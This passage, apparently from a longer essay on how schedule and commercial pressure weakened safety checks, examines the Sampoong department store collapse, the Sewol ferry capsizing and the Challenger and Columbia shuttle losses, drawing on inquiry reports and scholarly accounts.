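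Penn State's hour-by-hour account of the last day relies partly on a television documentary, so the exact times are uncertain. Shortly after eight in the morning, the facilities manager read a note from a night guard who had heard strange noises on the roof. At about ten he found large cracks around column 5E, and the restaurant there closed. Customers felt vibrations around midday, and the manager switched off the air conditioning. At four o'clock he told the store's head that the cracks had widened to about 10 centimetres since the morning. A structural engineer at the meeting recommended closing the store at once for urgent repairs, but the head refused.

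The executives ordered staff to fill the cracks on the fifth floor and move goods down to the basement, according to UNC Charlotte. Moving the goods suggests that they expected damage at the top of the building, perhaps a fallen ceiling, and thought the lower floors were safe. That might have been a reasonable guess in a building with beams, but in a flat slab building, a failure on an upper floor can bring all the floors down into the basement.

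The engineer could only advise the managers to close the store. Nearly two hours passed between the meeting and the collapse, more than enough time to empty a five-storey shop, but about 1,500 people were inside when it collapsed. The Seattle Times reported that managers left after deciding to take no action, and UNC Charlotte says that senior executives fled without warning anyone. It is unclear from either account whether they left because they had come to believe the engineer.

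Refusing to close the store was a bad decision even on purely financial grounds, though fear of lost sales is the usual explanation for it. After the collapse, the city, acting for the owner, offered $220,000 for each victim to the families, who were asking for $361,000 on average. At the lower figure, compensation for the 502 deaths came to about $110 million, or more than 200 days of sales at a little over $500,000 a day. Closing for a day would therefore have paid for itself if the chance of such a collapse was as high as one in 220, even without counting the loss of the building and the business or the prison sentences. The repairs would have taken longer than a day, and the executives would have had to explain the closure to customers, but an engineer had just told them to close at once. They had probably come to treat the cracks as a nuisance that could wait, since the building had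 stood for months with them.

Nobody had a deadline to meet on 29 June, so this was not schedule pressure in the usual sense. Pressure to keep selling works in a similar way, though, because stopping means accepting a sure loss today to avoid harm that might come later or not at all.

### The trials

In December 1995 a three-judge court found Lee Joon, who was 73, guilty of negligence and sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison. An appeal court later reduced this to seven and a half. His son Lee Han-sang, the store's president, received seven years for negligence and for bribing officials. The court also convicted 23 other people, with prison terms of between eight months and three years and fines of up to $17,000. Eleven defendants, mostly junior staff of the store and the construction companies, received suspended sentences. UNC Charlotte lists $17,000 as the amount of the largest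 bribe, so one of the two accounts may mix up the fines and the bribes.

The victims' relatives wanted both Lees executed, but Korean law did not allow the death penalty for negligence. The senior judge said that the defendants deserved stern punishment "for bribing relevant officials, thus causing a major disaster". That is a stronger claim than the engineers made, since the bribes only removed the people who might have objected to overloading the fifth floor. Even so, the trial showed why the official checks had failed, a question the Seongsu trials had left open.

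### The panel's ranking and the part played by haste

According to Chung, the panel found that the biggest cause was the owner's unauthorised changes to the building's design and use, which it classed as maintenance faults. These changes added heavy loads, and the cutting weakened the structure carrying them. Careless management and supervision of the construction came second. Poor architectural and structural planning, which made a chain collapse possible, came third, followed by neglect of the warning signs and the weak response on the last day.

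On that ranking, Sampoong is a weak example of a disaster caused by haste. But much of what the panel called maintenance happened before the store opened. The architects added the rubbish chute in December 1988, and the restaurants had official approval by November 1989. So the leading cause dates partly from construction, when there was a deadline to meet.

But a deadline does not explain why nobody recalculated the fifth floor. An engineer can check one floor for a new load in days or weeks, and a year passed between the completion of the frame and the opening. The owner did not commission the check in that year or in the five and a half years that followed, and probably would not have done so with a later opening date either.

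The harm from the schedule came earlier and was less visible. Work on the basement started before anyone had decided what the top floor was for. Builders elsewhere overlap design and construction to save time, which can be safe if the engineer fixes the loads at the start and has to approve every later change. Sampoong's builders also overlapped the two, but nobody enforced such a rule. Haste may also have contributed to the poor supervision of the steel and the drop panels, but the investigating panel blamed carelessness and did not mention a deadline.

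Chung puts the most weight on who had authority. Korean law reserved the design and supervision of buildings for architects and classed structural engineers as their assistants, so the engineer who had calculated the floor to hold skaters had no formal responsibility for what happened to it afterwards. Chung, a structural engineer, had a professional interest in this argument, but it fits the evidence from the site, where the engineer heard about changes by telephone and no one had to wait for his answer.

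## The Sewol ferry sinking of 2014

The owner of the ferry Sewol, Cheonghaejin Marine, ignored a calculated cargo limit, whereas nobody at Sampoong had calculated whether the fifth floor could carry restaurants. The company had bought the ship second-hand and added cabins to its upper decks, and the Korean Register, the classification society that inspects ships for the South Korean state, cut the ship's cargo limit from 2,482 tonnes to 987. On the evening of 15 April 2014 the Sewol left Incheon, the port west of Seoul, for the island of Jeju with about 2,142 tonnes of freight and vehicles. It capsized off the south-west coast the next morning. Of the 476 people on board, 304 died, most of them pupils from one high school on a class trip.

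The Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal, which investigates accidents at sea, and the Board of Audit and Inspection, which audits the government, both reported on the sinking that year. *System Theoretic Safety Analysis of the Sewol-Ho Ferry Accident in South Korea* (Kwon, 2016) summarises both reports and adds testimony from the trials. Much of that testimony came from defendants, who had reason to plead ignorance.

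### How the ship capsized

A ship's weight acts downward through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes up through the centre of the hull's underwater part. When the ship leans, the underwater part changes shape and the upward push moves towards the lower side, which turns the ship back upright. Engineers measure this tendency by the metacentric height, or GM. For small leans, the turning effect is proportional to weight × GM × sin θ, where θ is the angle of lean. Raising the centre of gravity by half a metre reduces GM by half a metre, and a ship with no GM will not right itself.

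Cheonghaejin bought the ship in 2012, when it was 18 years old, and added cabins for 117 more passengers. The work made the ship 239 tonnes heavier, with much of the weight high up. To compensate, the Register raised the minimum ballast from 370 tonnes to 1,703. Ballast is seawater carried in tanks at the bottom of the hull. On its last voyage the Sewol carried 761 tonnes of ballast.

The crew had pumped out ballast to hide the excess cargo. Every ship has a load line marked on its side and may not sail with the line under water. The line shows the total weight on board but not where the weight is. The Sewol had 1,155 tonnes too much cargo and 942 tonnes too little ballast, which together made it only about 210 tonnes heavier than it should have been, so the line stayed above water.

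Suppose a ferry weighs 10,000 tonnes and has a GM of 1.5 metres. If the crew removes 940 tonnes of water from the bottom and loads the same weight of cargo eight metres higher, the centre of gravity rises by 940 × 8 / 10,000, or about 0.75 metres, which halves the GM. Half-empty tanks reduce it further because the water in them runs to the low side. Burning fuel stored low in the hull also reduces it. The tribunal found that the Sewol was less stable by the morning than when it sailed.

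A ship leans outwards when it turns, by an angle given roughly by tan θ = v²h / (gR × GM), where v is the speed, R is the radius of the turn, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and h is the height of the centre of gravity above the point where the water pushes sideways on the hull. The Sewol was travelling at about 18 knots, or 9.3 metres a second. If R is 350 metres and h is 6 metres, a ferry at that speed leans about 6 degrees with a GM of 1.5 metres, 11 degrees with 0.75 and 17 degrees with 0.5. An unsecured steel container on a steel deck can begin to slide at 6 to 11 degrees.

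Cargo that has slid to one side then keeps the ship leaning after the turn ends. If 1,000 tonnes moves five metres sideways, the centre of gravity of a 10,000-tonne ship moves half a metre the same way. With a GM of half a metre, the ship would come to rest leaning at about 45 degrees. The formula is unreliable at such steep angles, but it shows why the lashings mattered as much as the weight.

At 8.48 on 16 April the third mate ordered two five-degree turns to the right. The regular captain, who was on leave, had told her never to turn by more than that because he knew the ship righted itself poorly. The Sewol swung far more sharply than she had ordered and within a minute was leaning 20 degrees to the left. The cargo slid, and water came in through the bow and stern doors, whose worn seals the first mate had reported weeks earlier. By 8.50 the ship was leaning 30 degrees.

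The ship took well over an hour to sink, so most of the deaths were still avoidable. A crew member at the passenger desk told people to stay in their cabins, thinking that movement might make the list worse, and the announcements continued until about 9.52. By then the captain had left on the first coastguard boat. He is serving a life sentence for murder by omission. Kwon reports that the company budgeted two dollars per crew member for safety training and spent it on the paper for a certificate.

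### Four approvals

The Sewol needed a licence for its route, approval of its conversion and its operating rules, and permission to leave port on each voyage.

Cheonghaejin already ran one ferry between Incheon and Jeju, and had to apply to the government to add a second. *The Legacies of State Corporatism in Korea* (You and Park, 2017) reports that the company fabricated documents for the application. Its source for this is a book by a Korean lawyers' association, whose members were sharp critics of the government.

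The Register examined the conversion from October 2012 to February 2013. According to the audit board, it accepted a stability calculation that counted each cargo container at 3 tonnes instead of 5.65. The Register also approved the work without looking at the drawings for lashing vehicles, and investigators later found that 58 of the 66 vehicles could not have been lashed properly. Even so, its review produced the limit of 987 tonnes, which would probably have saved the ship if enforced. But the Register sent its report only to the owner. The coastguard and the Korea Shipping Association, which checked ferries before they sailed, apparently did not know about the new limit until after the disaster, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea ferry was ‘routinely overloaded’ with cargo*.

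The coastguard's Incheon station then had to approve the company's operating rules for the ship. A screening committee noticed that documents were missing or incomplete and asked for them, but the coastguard approved the rules without them. The rules left out both the ballast requirement and the overall cargo limit. The reviewing officers had assumed that the company copied its figures from the Register's certificate, which they could have asked to see. Even if the rules had included these limits, Cheonghaejin would have faced no penalty for breaking them, because a 1983 change in the law had removed the penalty.

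The last approval depended on a safety manager employed by the shipping association. He was supposed to count the passengers and check that the cargo was within the limit and secure. On 15 April he looked at the load line, which his office checked with binoculars from about 90 metres away. The third mate gave him a checklist on which she had marked the hull, engines and lashings "good" and the lifesaving equipment "perfect", but had left the boxes for passengers, vehicles and cargo blank. The ship sailed at nine. At about half past nine the crew telephoned with invented figures, which the manager wrote on the form before filing it.

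The association's check could stop a ship. The day before, the same manager had held back Cheonghaejin's other ferry, the Ohamana, because its load line was under water. The Ohamana's captain had also refused to load about 60 tonnes of construction machinery, which went onto the Sewol the next day. But the inspector checked only the load line, so a crew could pass by pumping out ballast, which made the ship more dangerous.

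### Inspectors paid by the inspected

Park Chung-hee's government created the safety managers in 1972, after an overloaded ferry, the Namyoung, sank in December 1970 and killed more than 300 people. You and Park explain that the government did not want to pay for the managers, so it had the shipping association appoint them and made the ferry companies pay.

This was a particularly risky way to delegate inspection, because every ship that a manager stopped belonged to one of his employer's customers. The association was the only legally recognised representative of shipowners, and it earned most of its income from selling insurance and fuel to its members. Prosecutors found that it often reprimanded managers who enforced the rules strictly, and treated them unfairly in other ways. The managers had also lost the power to stop an unsafe ship themselves. By 2014 they could formally only ask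 the coastguard to do so, although the Ohamana case suggests that they could still delay a ship in practice.

The managers' workload also grew. Their number fell from 91 to 74 between 1995 and 2012, while ferry passengers rose by about 70 per cent between 2001 and 2013. In 2011 some members of the National Assembly proposed a bill to move the managers to an independent marine safety body. The government opposed the bill, and it failed. The managers moved only after the Sewol sank.

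Government officials might have corrected for this by supervising the association closely, but many of them could expect to work in the industry later. Ten of the association's twelve chairmen had held senior government posts, as had eight of the twelve former heads of the Register. Koreans call such jobs parachute appointments. Former officials can lobby their old colleagues, and serving officials have a reason not to annoy a future employer.

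From 1981, South Korean law barred senior officials from joining companies in their own field for two years after they retired, but it did not cover industry associations, so officials went there instead. The National Assembly extended the ban to these associations in 2001, but the presidential decree implementing the amendment exempted any organisation that did work delegated by the government. Each inspection that a ministry delegated to an outside body therefore created posts for the ministry's own retired staff, which gave officials a personal interest in delegating more. You and Park think that senior officials influenced the decree's wording, but they infer this from who benefited.

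Former officials can also bring expertise, and a ship register needs people who understand regulation. The numbers show how many officials had an interest in pleasing the industry, but not that any of them relaxed a particular rule for the Sewol.

There is better evidence of influence over the rules themselves. In 1996 the government announced that coastal ferries would have to follow the International Safety Management Code from 2002. The code requires shipping companies to write down their safety procedures and submit to audits. The coastal ferry companies objected that they already had the safety managers, and the government dropped the plan. You and Park cite the association's own publication for this. The safety managers, a weak check, thus helped to keep out the stronger code. A consultant quoted in Professional Mariner's *Sewol disaster demonstrates the danger of ignoring cargo load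 limits* said that the crew would have had a right to report violations if the code had applied to the Sewol.

The government also tightened and then loosened the limit on a ferry's age. After fatal accidents it cut the limit from 30 years to 25 in 1973, and to 20 in 1984. In 1991 it allowed extensions of up to five years, and from 2009 it allowed ferries to sail until they were 30. The association had lobbied for the last change and in 2006 had paid researchers at Seoul National University to study the question. They found that most advanced countries had no age limit but did apply the safety code to coastal ferries. When the government raised the limit, it did not consider adopting the code. The number of coastal ferries over 20 years old rose from 22 in 2008 to 67 in 2013.

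### Bribery, deregulation or capture

After the sinking, most Koreans blamed corruption, and many scholars blamed deregulation and privatisation. The researchers You and Park favour a third explanation, regulatory capture. They ask what evidence we should expect to find if each explanation were true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Meals and entertainment for coastguard officials; forged documents | Prosecutors looked for bribes between Cheonghaejin and the Register and found none |
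| Deregulation | Higher age limit; less safety training for experienced crew | The inspection system dates from the 1960s and 1970s; the state still controlled routes and fares |
| Capture | Strict managers reprimanded; safety code dropped after industry objections; former officials running both inspection bodies | Some failures could come from ignorance or lack of staff |

There is some evidence of bribery in the Sewol case, though less than at Sampoong, where twelve officials were guilty of taking bribes. The Register's head of delegated inspections and five witnesses from the shipping association missed the National Assembly inquiry's hearing on 1 July 2014 because they were in custody. Their detention does not prove bribery, and You and Park's account of the prosecutors' findings mostly concerns neglect and collusion. The clearest exchange of gifts for favours was between a salvage company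 and coastguard officers who had given it early news of accidents.

The case that deregulation contributed to the disaster is stronger than You and Park allow when it comes to crew safety training, which bears directly on the botched evacuation. According to the audit board, changes to the law in 1999 and 2007 excused crew with a year's experience from repeating this training every five years. Only 33 of 489 captains and mates on coastal ferries repeated it in the five years before the sinking, and the Sewol's crew had gone between 7 and 19 years without it.

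The higher age limit explains less. The old rules also allowed an 18-year-old ship, and the change mainly gave Cheonghaejin more years to recover its money, which may have persuaded it to buy the ship. The ship had worked in Japan for 18 years without an accident. You and Park reasonably argue that with the required ballast and its cargo within the limit, it would not have capsized at any age. They also report that ferry accidents rose from an average of 13.6 a year in 2003–07 to 17 in 2008–12, but the increase proves little because the figures aren't adjusted for growth in traffic.

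Regulatory capture explains why the checks stayed weak for forty years better than it explains particular mistakes. An officer who assumes that a company copied its figures correctly may be captured, overworked or careless, and the paperwork looks the same in all three cases. The definition is also loose, since nearly any lax rule that saves an industry money fits it.

Cheonghaejin was under strong financial pressure even though it had been the only ferry company on the Incheon–Jeju route for 20 years. Single companies ran 85 of the country's 99 coastal routes, and the state capped fares in return for these monopolies. Passengers were also switching to aircraft, so Cheonghaejin turned to freight, which came to provide 70 to 75 per cent of the ship's revenue. Professional Mariner cites reports that overloading earned the company an extra 2.9 million dollars.

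You and Park go further and argue that competition would have made the ships safer. They point out that Korea's international ferry companies, which compete with foreign ones, hire better crews and train them more. The Register was also stricter with these companies, and from 2000 refused to register international passenger ships more than 20 years old. But international ferries also have to follow the safety code, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of competition and the rules. It does show that the same country and inspectors could do better when someone outside the domestic industry was checking.

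### Overloaded 246 times

Between March 2013 and 15 April 2014, the Sewol made 393 one-way trips. According to Professional Mariner, it exceeded its cargo limit on 246 of them and the records show no cargo on the other 147, so every trip with recorded cargo was overloaded.

The Register had the limit and other offices received the cargo figures, but no rule required them to share this information, and they didn't. Anyone who compared the two would have seen that the ship was over the limit.

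Seongsu was a doubtful case of normalization of deviance because the city had never measured how far traffic exceeded the bridge's design load. The Sewol fits the term much better, since people in the company knew the limit. The company's safety director, who had led the purchase of the ship, knew both the 987-tonne cargo limit and the 1,703 tonnes of ballast the ship required. He testified that he knew the overloading was dangerous but that it slipped his mind as time passed without a serious accident. The third mate had learned from her predecessor to hand in the checklist with blanks, and thought this was the official procedure.

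Warnings about the ferry's safety had no effect. In November 2013 it leaned about 15 degrees, and bricks and bottles slid across the first deck. The accident report went to the company's president, who changed nothing, and some of the crew resigned. The regular captain used to joke at the office that the Sewol was the most dangerous ferry in the country. The substitute captain on its last voyage had stopped complaining to the company because it never listened. When the third mate told the regular captain not to sail with so many lorries on board, he answered that removing them would lead to many claims from the drivers.

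Some of the company's managers may have misunderstood the danger. The president testified that he thought spreading the cargo evenly solved the problem and that the ship could still carry its old load. That load would have been 2,482 tonnes, so by his reasoning the Sewol was within its limit on the day it sank. Ignorance would have helped his defence, but it is also consistent with how the company ran the ship.

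### What turned the ship

Investigators have agreed since 2014 that the Sewol was unstable and overloaded and that its cargo was badly secured, but they have disagreed about why it turned so sharply.

| Inquiry | Cause of the sharp turn | Outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime tribunal, 2014 | Bad steering by the helmsman | Not among its causes |
| Audit board, 2014 | Bad steering by the helmsman | Not among its causes |
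| Investigation of the raised hull, 2018 | Stuck valve in the steering gear | Members divided |
| Social disasters commission, 2020–22 | Stuck valve unlikely; no cause established | Not established |
| Maritime tribunal, ruling of November 2024 | Fault in the steering gear | Ruled out |

The first two inquiries worked while the ship lay on the seabed, and the audit board finished its investigation in little more than a month. The helmsman told the court that he had been trying to correct the list when he heard an order to turn "in the opposite direction". He and the person who gave the order may have misunderstood each other. No one could examine the steering gear at the time to test his account.

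A special commission set up by law in 2015 had little chance to settle the matter. Park Jong-woon, who headed one of its subcommittees, wrote in 2016 that the commission took eight months to get its staff and budget. It had investigated for only about ten months when the government ended its inquiries that June.

Salvagers raised the ship in 2017 and brought it ashore. Investigators then examined the hull and pointed to an electrically operated valve in one of the steering pumps, which could have stuck and turned the rudder hard over, but they disagreed about whether to rule out an outside impact, such as a collision with a submarine. In November 2020 the social disasters commission announced the results of its own tests on such a valve, which indicated that a steering fault was unlikely to have caused the turn (Jeong, *Rapid Turn Before Sewol Ferry Sinking, Low Possibility of 'Rudder Component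 Malfunction'*). The commission finished its work in 2022 without establishing a cause.

The tribunal's second ruling came in November 2024 and became public on 14 April 2025, according to Baird Maritime's *South Korean investigators cite stability and steering issues in Sewol ferry tragedy*. It reversed the 2014 finding. The panel blamed the steering gear and cleared the helmsman, as China News Service reported from Yonhap, the South Korean news agency. The Maritime Executive's *Safety Panel Rules That Sewol Sinking Started With a Steering Failure* (2025) identifies the part as a valve on the second steering pump. The panel found no marks on the hull suggesting a collision. *Report Reveals Technical and Human Failures in 2014 Sewol Ferry Disaster* (Schuler, 2025) gives slightly different loads from that ruling, 2,215 tonnes against a limit of 1,077, which is still more than twice the safe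 load. The operator appealed to the central tribunal.

The valve explanation fits the wreck better than a collision does, though the 2020 tests count against it. The dispute matters more for judging the helmsman than for judging the inspection system. Steering gear fails and helmsmen make mistakes, so a ferry needs enough stability to survive a hard turn from either cause, and every inquiry found that the Sewol lacked it.

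### The timetable and the fog

The Sewol was due to leave at 6:30 p.m. but left at about 9 p.m. because of thick fog. Neither of the 2014 inquiries listed the fog or the delay as a cause, and reports of the 2024 ruling do not mention them, but Kwon includes both in the chain of events that led to the capsizing. More vehicles arrived at about 8:45 p.m., and the crew loaded them without securing them properly.

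The tribunal listed the company's preference for cost, profit and schedule over safety among the contributing factors. It recommended that the loading plan be ready 24 hours ahead and that loading finish early enough for an inspection. The tribunal thus officially found that the timetable had left no time for a check, a finding that neither the Seongsu courts nor the Sampoong panel made about an inspector.

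Witnesses described how this happened. Cheonghaejin accepted vehicles until ten minutes before sailing, so the safety manager could not inspect a finished load. After a fire on another ferry in 2011, the association had told its managers to count passengers and containers themselves. When one manager stopped the loading to count, crew and passengers complained about the delay, so he checked only briefly and let the ship sail. He told his superior about the complaints but got no guidance, and from then on he reported overloading and bad lashing only if the load line was under water. The men who lashed the cargo were also short of time. The rules required them to secure each item before the next came aboard, but they had to wait until everything was loaded, and by then there was little room to work and too few straps. They tied about 170 tonnes of steel beams and bars on top of the containers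 with ordinary rope.

Even with unlimited time to strap down the cargo, the load would have been illegal, because the ship carried 2,142 tonnes and its limit was 987. Fog delayed its last departure by two and a half hours, and nobody used that time to inspect the ship.

The delay may also have mattered because it meant that the third mate was on watch when the ship turned. Had the ship left on time, it would have reached that place at about a quarter past six, more than an hour before her watch began. She had often taken the Sewol through the nearby channel on the way back from Jeju, but never in this direction. If the steering gear failed, as the tribunal now holds, a more experienced officer might have done no better. The first mate also forgot about the delay. When he sent the first distress call from the bridge at 8.55, he thought the ship was close to Jeju and called the traffic station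 there. The nearer station, at Jindo, heard about the accident eleven minutes later, but a call from a pupil on board had already brought out the coastguard.

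## The Challenger and Columbia space shuttle losses

The tribunal that examined the Sewol listed the timetable as one contributing factor among several. The American inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia looked much harder at schedules. The shuttle was a reusable craft that NASA, the US space agency, launched with two solid-fuel boosters and a large external tank. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each shuttle died.

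President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the first loss. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, has a chapter on the pressure to fly more often. Seventeen years later, a second board found that some of the same faults had returned.

### The booster joint

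The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster from steel segments that crews stacked at the launch site. The bottom edge of one segment slotted into a groove in the top of the one below. Putty and two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, were meant to keep burning gas from escaping through the joint.

Thiokol's engineers had calculated that pressure inside the booster would close the joint and squeeze the rings tighter. In a 1977 test, the steel walls bulged and the joint instead opened by up to 1.3 millimetres in the first moments after ignition, which could leave the second ring out of contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign that October. In 1978 he drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure", but the Rogers Commission found no reply to it. Thiokol did not think the movement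 would cause significant problems. NASA had chosen the company largely on cost, although its selection board had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development.

In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring could not be relied on, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive the failure of one part, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. The shuttle had already flown five times with the joint, so the waiver came close to after-the-fact approval.

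Cold made the problem worse because it stiffened the rubber, which then sprang back more slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then pulled the plates apart at about the speed the joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real launch, the second ring had little chance of sealing the joint after the first third of a second.

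### Damage that became acceptable

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the shuttle's O-rings, but it did on the second flight. As the damage got worse, the explanations for it became more elaborate.

| Flight | What engineers found | Official explanation | What NASA then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 1.3 mm into a first ring | Holes in the putty | An isolated fault, left out of the next flight's review |
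| February 1984 | Burns on first rings in two joints | At most 2.3 mm could burn away, and a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a test | Some burning on any flight |
| January 1985, at 53°F (12°C) | Gas had passed the first ring and heated the second | Exceptionally cold weather, with a backup ring in place | Gas getting past the first ring |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm; the second was burned too | A leak test at too low a pressure | Further flights, each with a waiver |

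The 1984 argument left a margin of about 5 per cent and relied on a calculated maximum that the April 1985 flight exceeded by nearly 90 per cent. The managers could say that this had happened in the nozzle joint, which had a different shape, and that they had since corrected the leak test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the calculation had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other.

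The leak test contributed to the damage. Crews pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed, and at higher pressure the air blew holes in the putty, through which jets of hot gas could later reach the rubber. The nozzle joint was damaged on 12 per cent of flights when crews tested it at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes, but they kept the higher pressure because a ring that did not seal could pass a weaker test.

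After the April damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until managers had dealt with the problem. This was a kind of hold point, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did so for each of the next six flights. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Rogers asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed closing one that nobody had fixed, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake.

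By then some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly had warned the company's vice-president for engineering in writing that a failed joint could kill people. The company set up a small team to redesign the seal, and in October one of its managers opened a progress report with the word "HELP!"

### The call on the eve of the launch

On 27 January high winds postponed Challenger's launch by a day, and forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the new launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked NASA for a telephone conference, and the main discussion began at 8.45 that evening. Boisjoly and his colleagues showed that gas had leaked worst on the coldest flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

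NASA's managers found a gap in the engineers' evidence, since a flight at 75°F had also leaked gas past a ring. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April.

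Thiokol's people then left the line for what was meant to be five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked if anyone on the line disagreed.

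Lund later said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a flight was safe, but that evening it was trying, and failing, to prove that the booster would fail. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had. Nobody had invited a safety officer to the call.

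Better evidence was already in NASA's files. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and those ranged from 53 to 75 degrees without an obvious pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four launches at 63 degrees or below had damage in the joints between segments, against three of the twenty at 66 or above. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F when the booster ignited. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 earlier flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the case, because the commission chose the dividing line afterwards, but anyone on the call could have made the comparison by hand in an hour.

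### Twenty-four flights a year

NASA once planned to launch a shuttle every week. By 1985 it had reduced the target to 24 flights a year by 1990, but it flew only nine times in 1985 and scheduled 15 flights for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had set the rate without checking whether it had the staff, parts and equipment to achieve it. The two flight simulators could train crews for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or longer. Mechanics took 45 of the parts for Challenger's last flight from other shuttles because the stores had none.

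The high flight rate did more harm by leaving NASA less time to learn from each launch before the next than it did through these shortages, none of which caused the O-ring failure. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found burned O-rings in that shuttle's boosters, which had been at 58 degrees Fahrenheit when they ignited. This was further evidence of damage on cool flights, but it came too late for the review.

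The commission looked for pressure from outside NASA and found none, despite rumours that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. The pressure came from inside the programme, over years. One more day's delay would have done NASA little harm. Mulloy's remark about April suggests he was more worried about a 53-degree minimum launch temperature, which could have ruled out many winter launches in a programme that was already behind.

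### Vaughan's account

The commission's findings seemed to show that managers had broken their own rules and risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same when she chose Challenger as a case for her research on misconduct by organisations. In the thirteenth month of that research, she checked three of the most controversial rule violations in the commission's report against NASA's written procedures and found that all three actions had complied with the rules. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that her hypothesis "went into the trash can".

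Vaughan went through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct the decisions on the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the engineers and managers had repeated the same sequence. A test or a flight produced a sign of danger, which they formally recognised as an added risk and analysed. The analysis gave them a reason to think the damage had a limit, and an official signed a document accepting the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. The next time, people compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. This process, called normalization of deviance, moved the baseline a little further each time.

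Vaughan argues that people inside the programme did not see a steady slide towards disaster, because flights with damage were followed by flights without it. The coldest launch seemed to be the result of unusual Florida weather that was unlikely to recur. By 1985 burned rings were common enough to seem routine. The structure of the organisation also hid information, because each level of management received a shorter summary than the one below. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis reached headquarters as a single page that did not mention temperature.

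Even the call on the eve of the launch fits this account. NASA expected engineers to support a claim with numbers, and Thiokol's engineers had few. The managers were therefore applying their normal standard of proof when they rejected an argument based on observation and judgement. Pressure to fly on time shaped what everybody regarded as reasonable, without anyone having to weigh the crew's lives against the schedule.

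Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that penalties deter only people who know they are doing wrong. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. If she is right, prison sentences like those from the Sampoong trial would do little to prevent a disaster like Challenger.

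### Objections to Vaughan

Astronomy magazine reports that the dominant theory until Vaughan's book appeared was groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony ahead of doubt. Groupthink explains the silence at the end of the call, but not the two hours of open disagreement before it.

The commission's own evidence is a stronger argument against her. Lund changed his recommendation after his main customer objected to it, without any new data on temperature. His colleagues had told him what might happen. Managers knew about the risk and chose to run it, even if they underestimated it. Marshall also broke NASA's rules by not reporting launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston. Asking engineers to close an unsolved problem looks more like tidying the record than misreading a risk.

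Vaughan's account is convincing for the years before January 1986, when dozens of people reviewed the joint and almost all accepted it. It is weaker for the evening before the launch, when experts objected and managers overruled them. Both explanations can be true, since managers who have accepted a little more damage each year will find it easier to dismiss a warning.

### Columbia and the station deadline

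About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing roughly three-quarters of a kilogram came off the external tank and struck the front of the left wing. It broke a hole in a panel that protected the wing from heat. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot gas flowed through the hole into the wing.

The shuttle's specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the craft. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents after each landing, and NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers decided not to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged them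 to resolve it before flying again. They ordered a study instead and let its deadline slip until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's.

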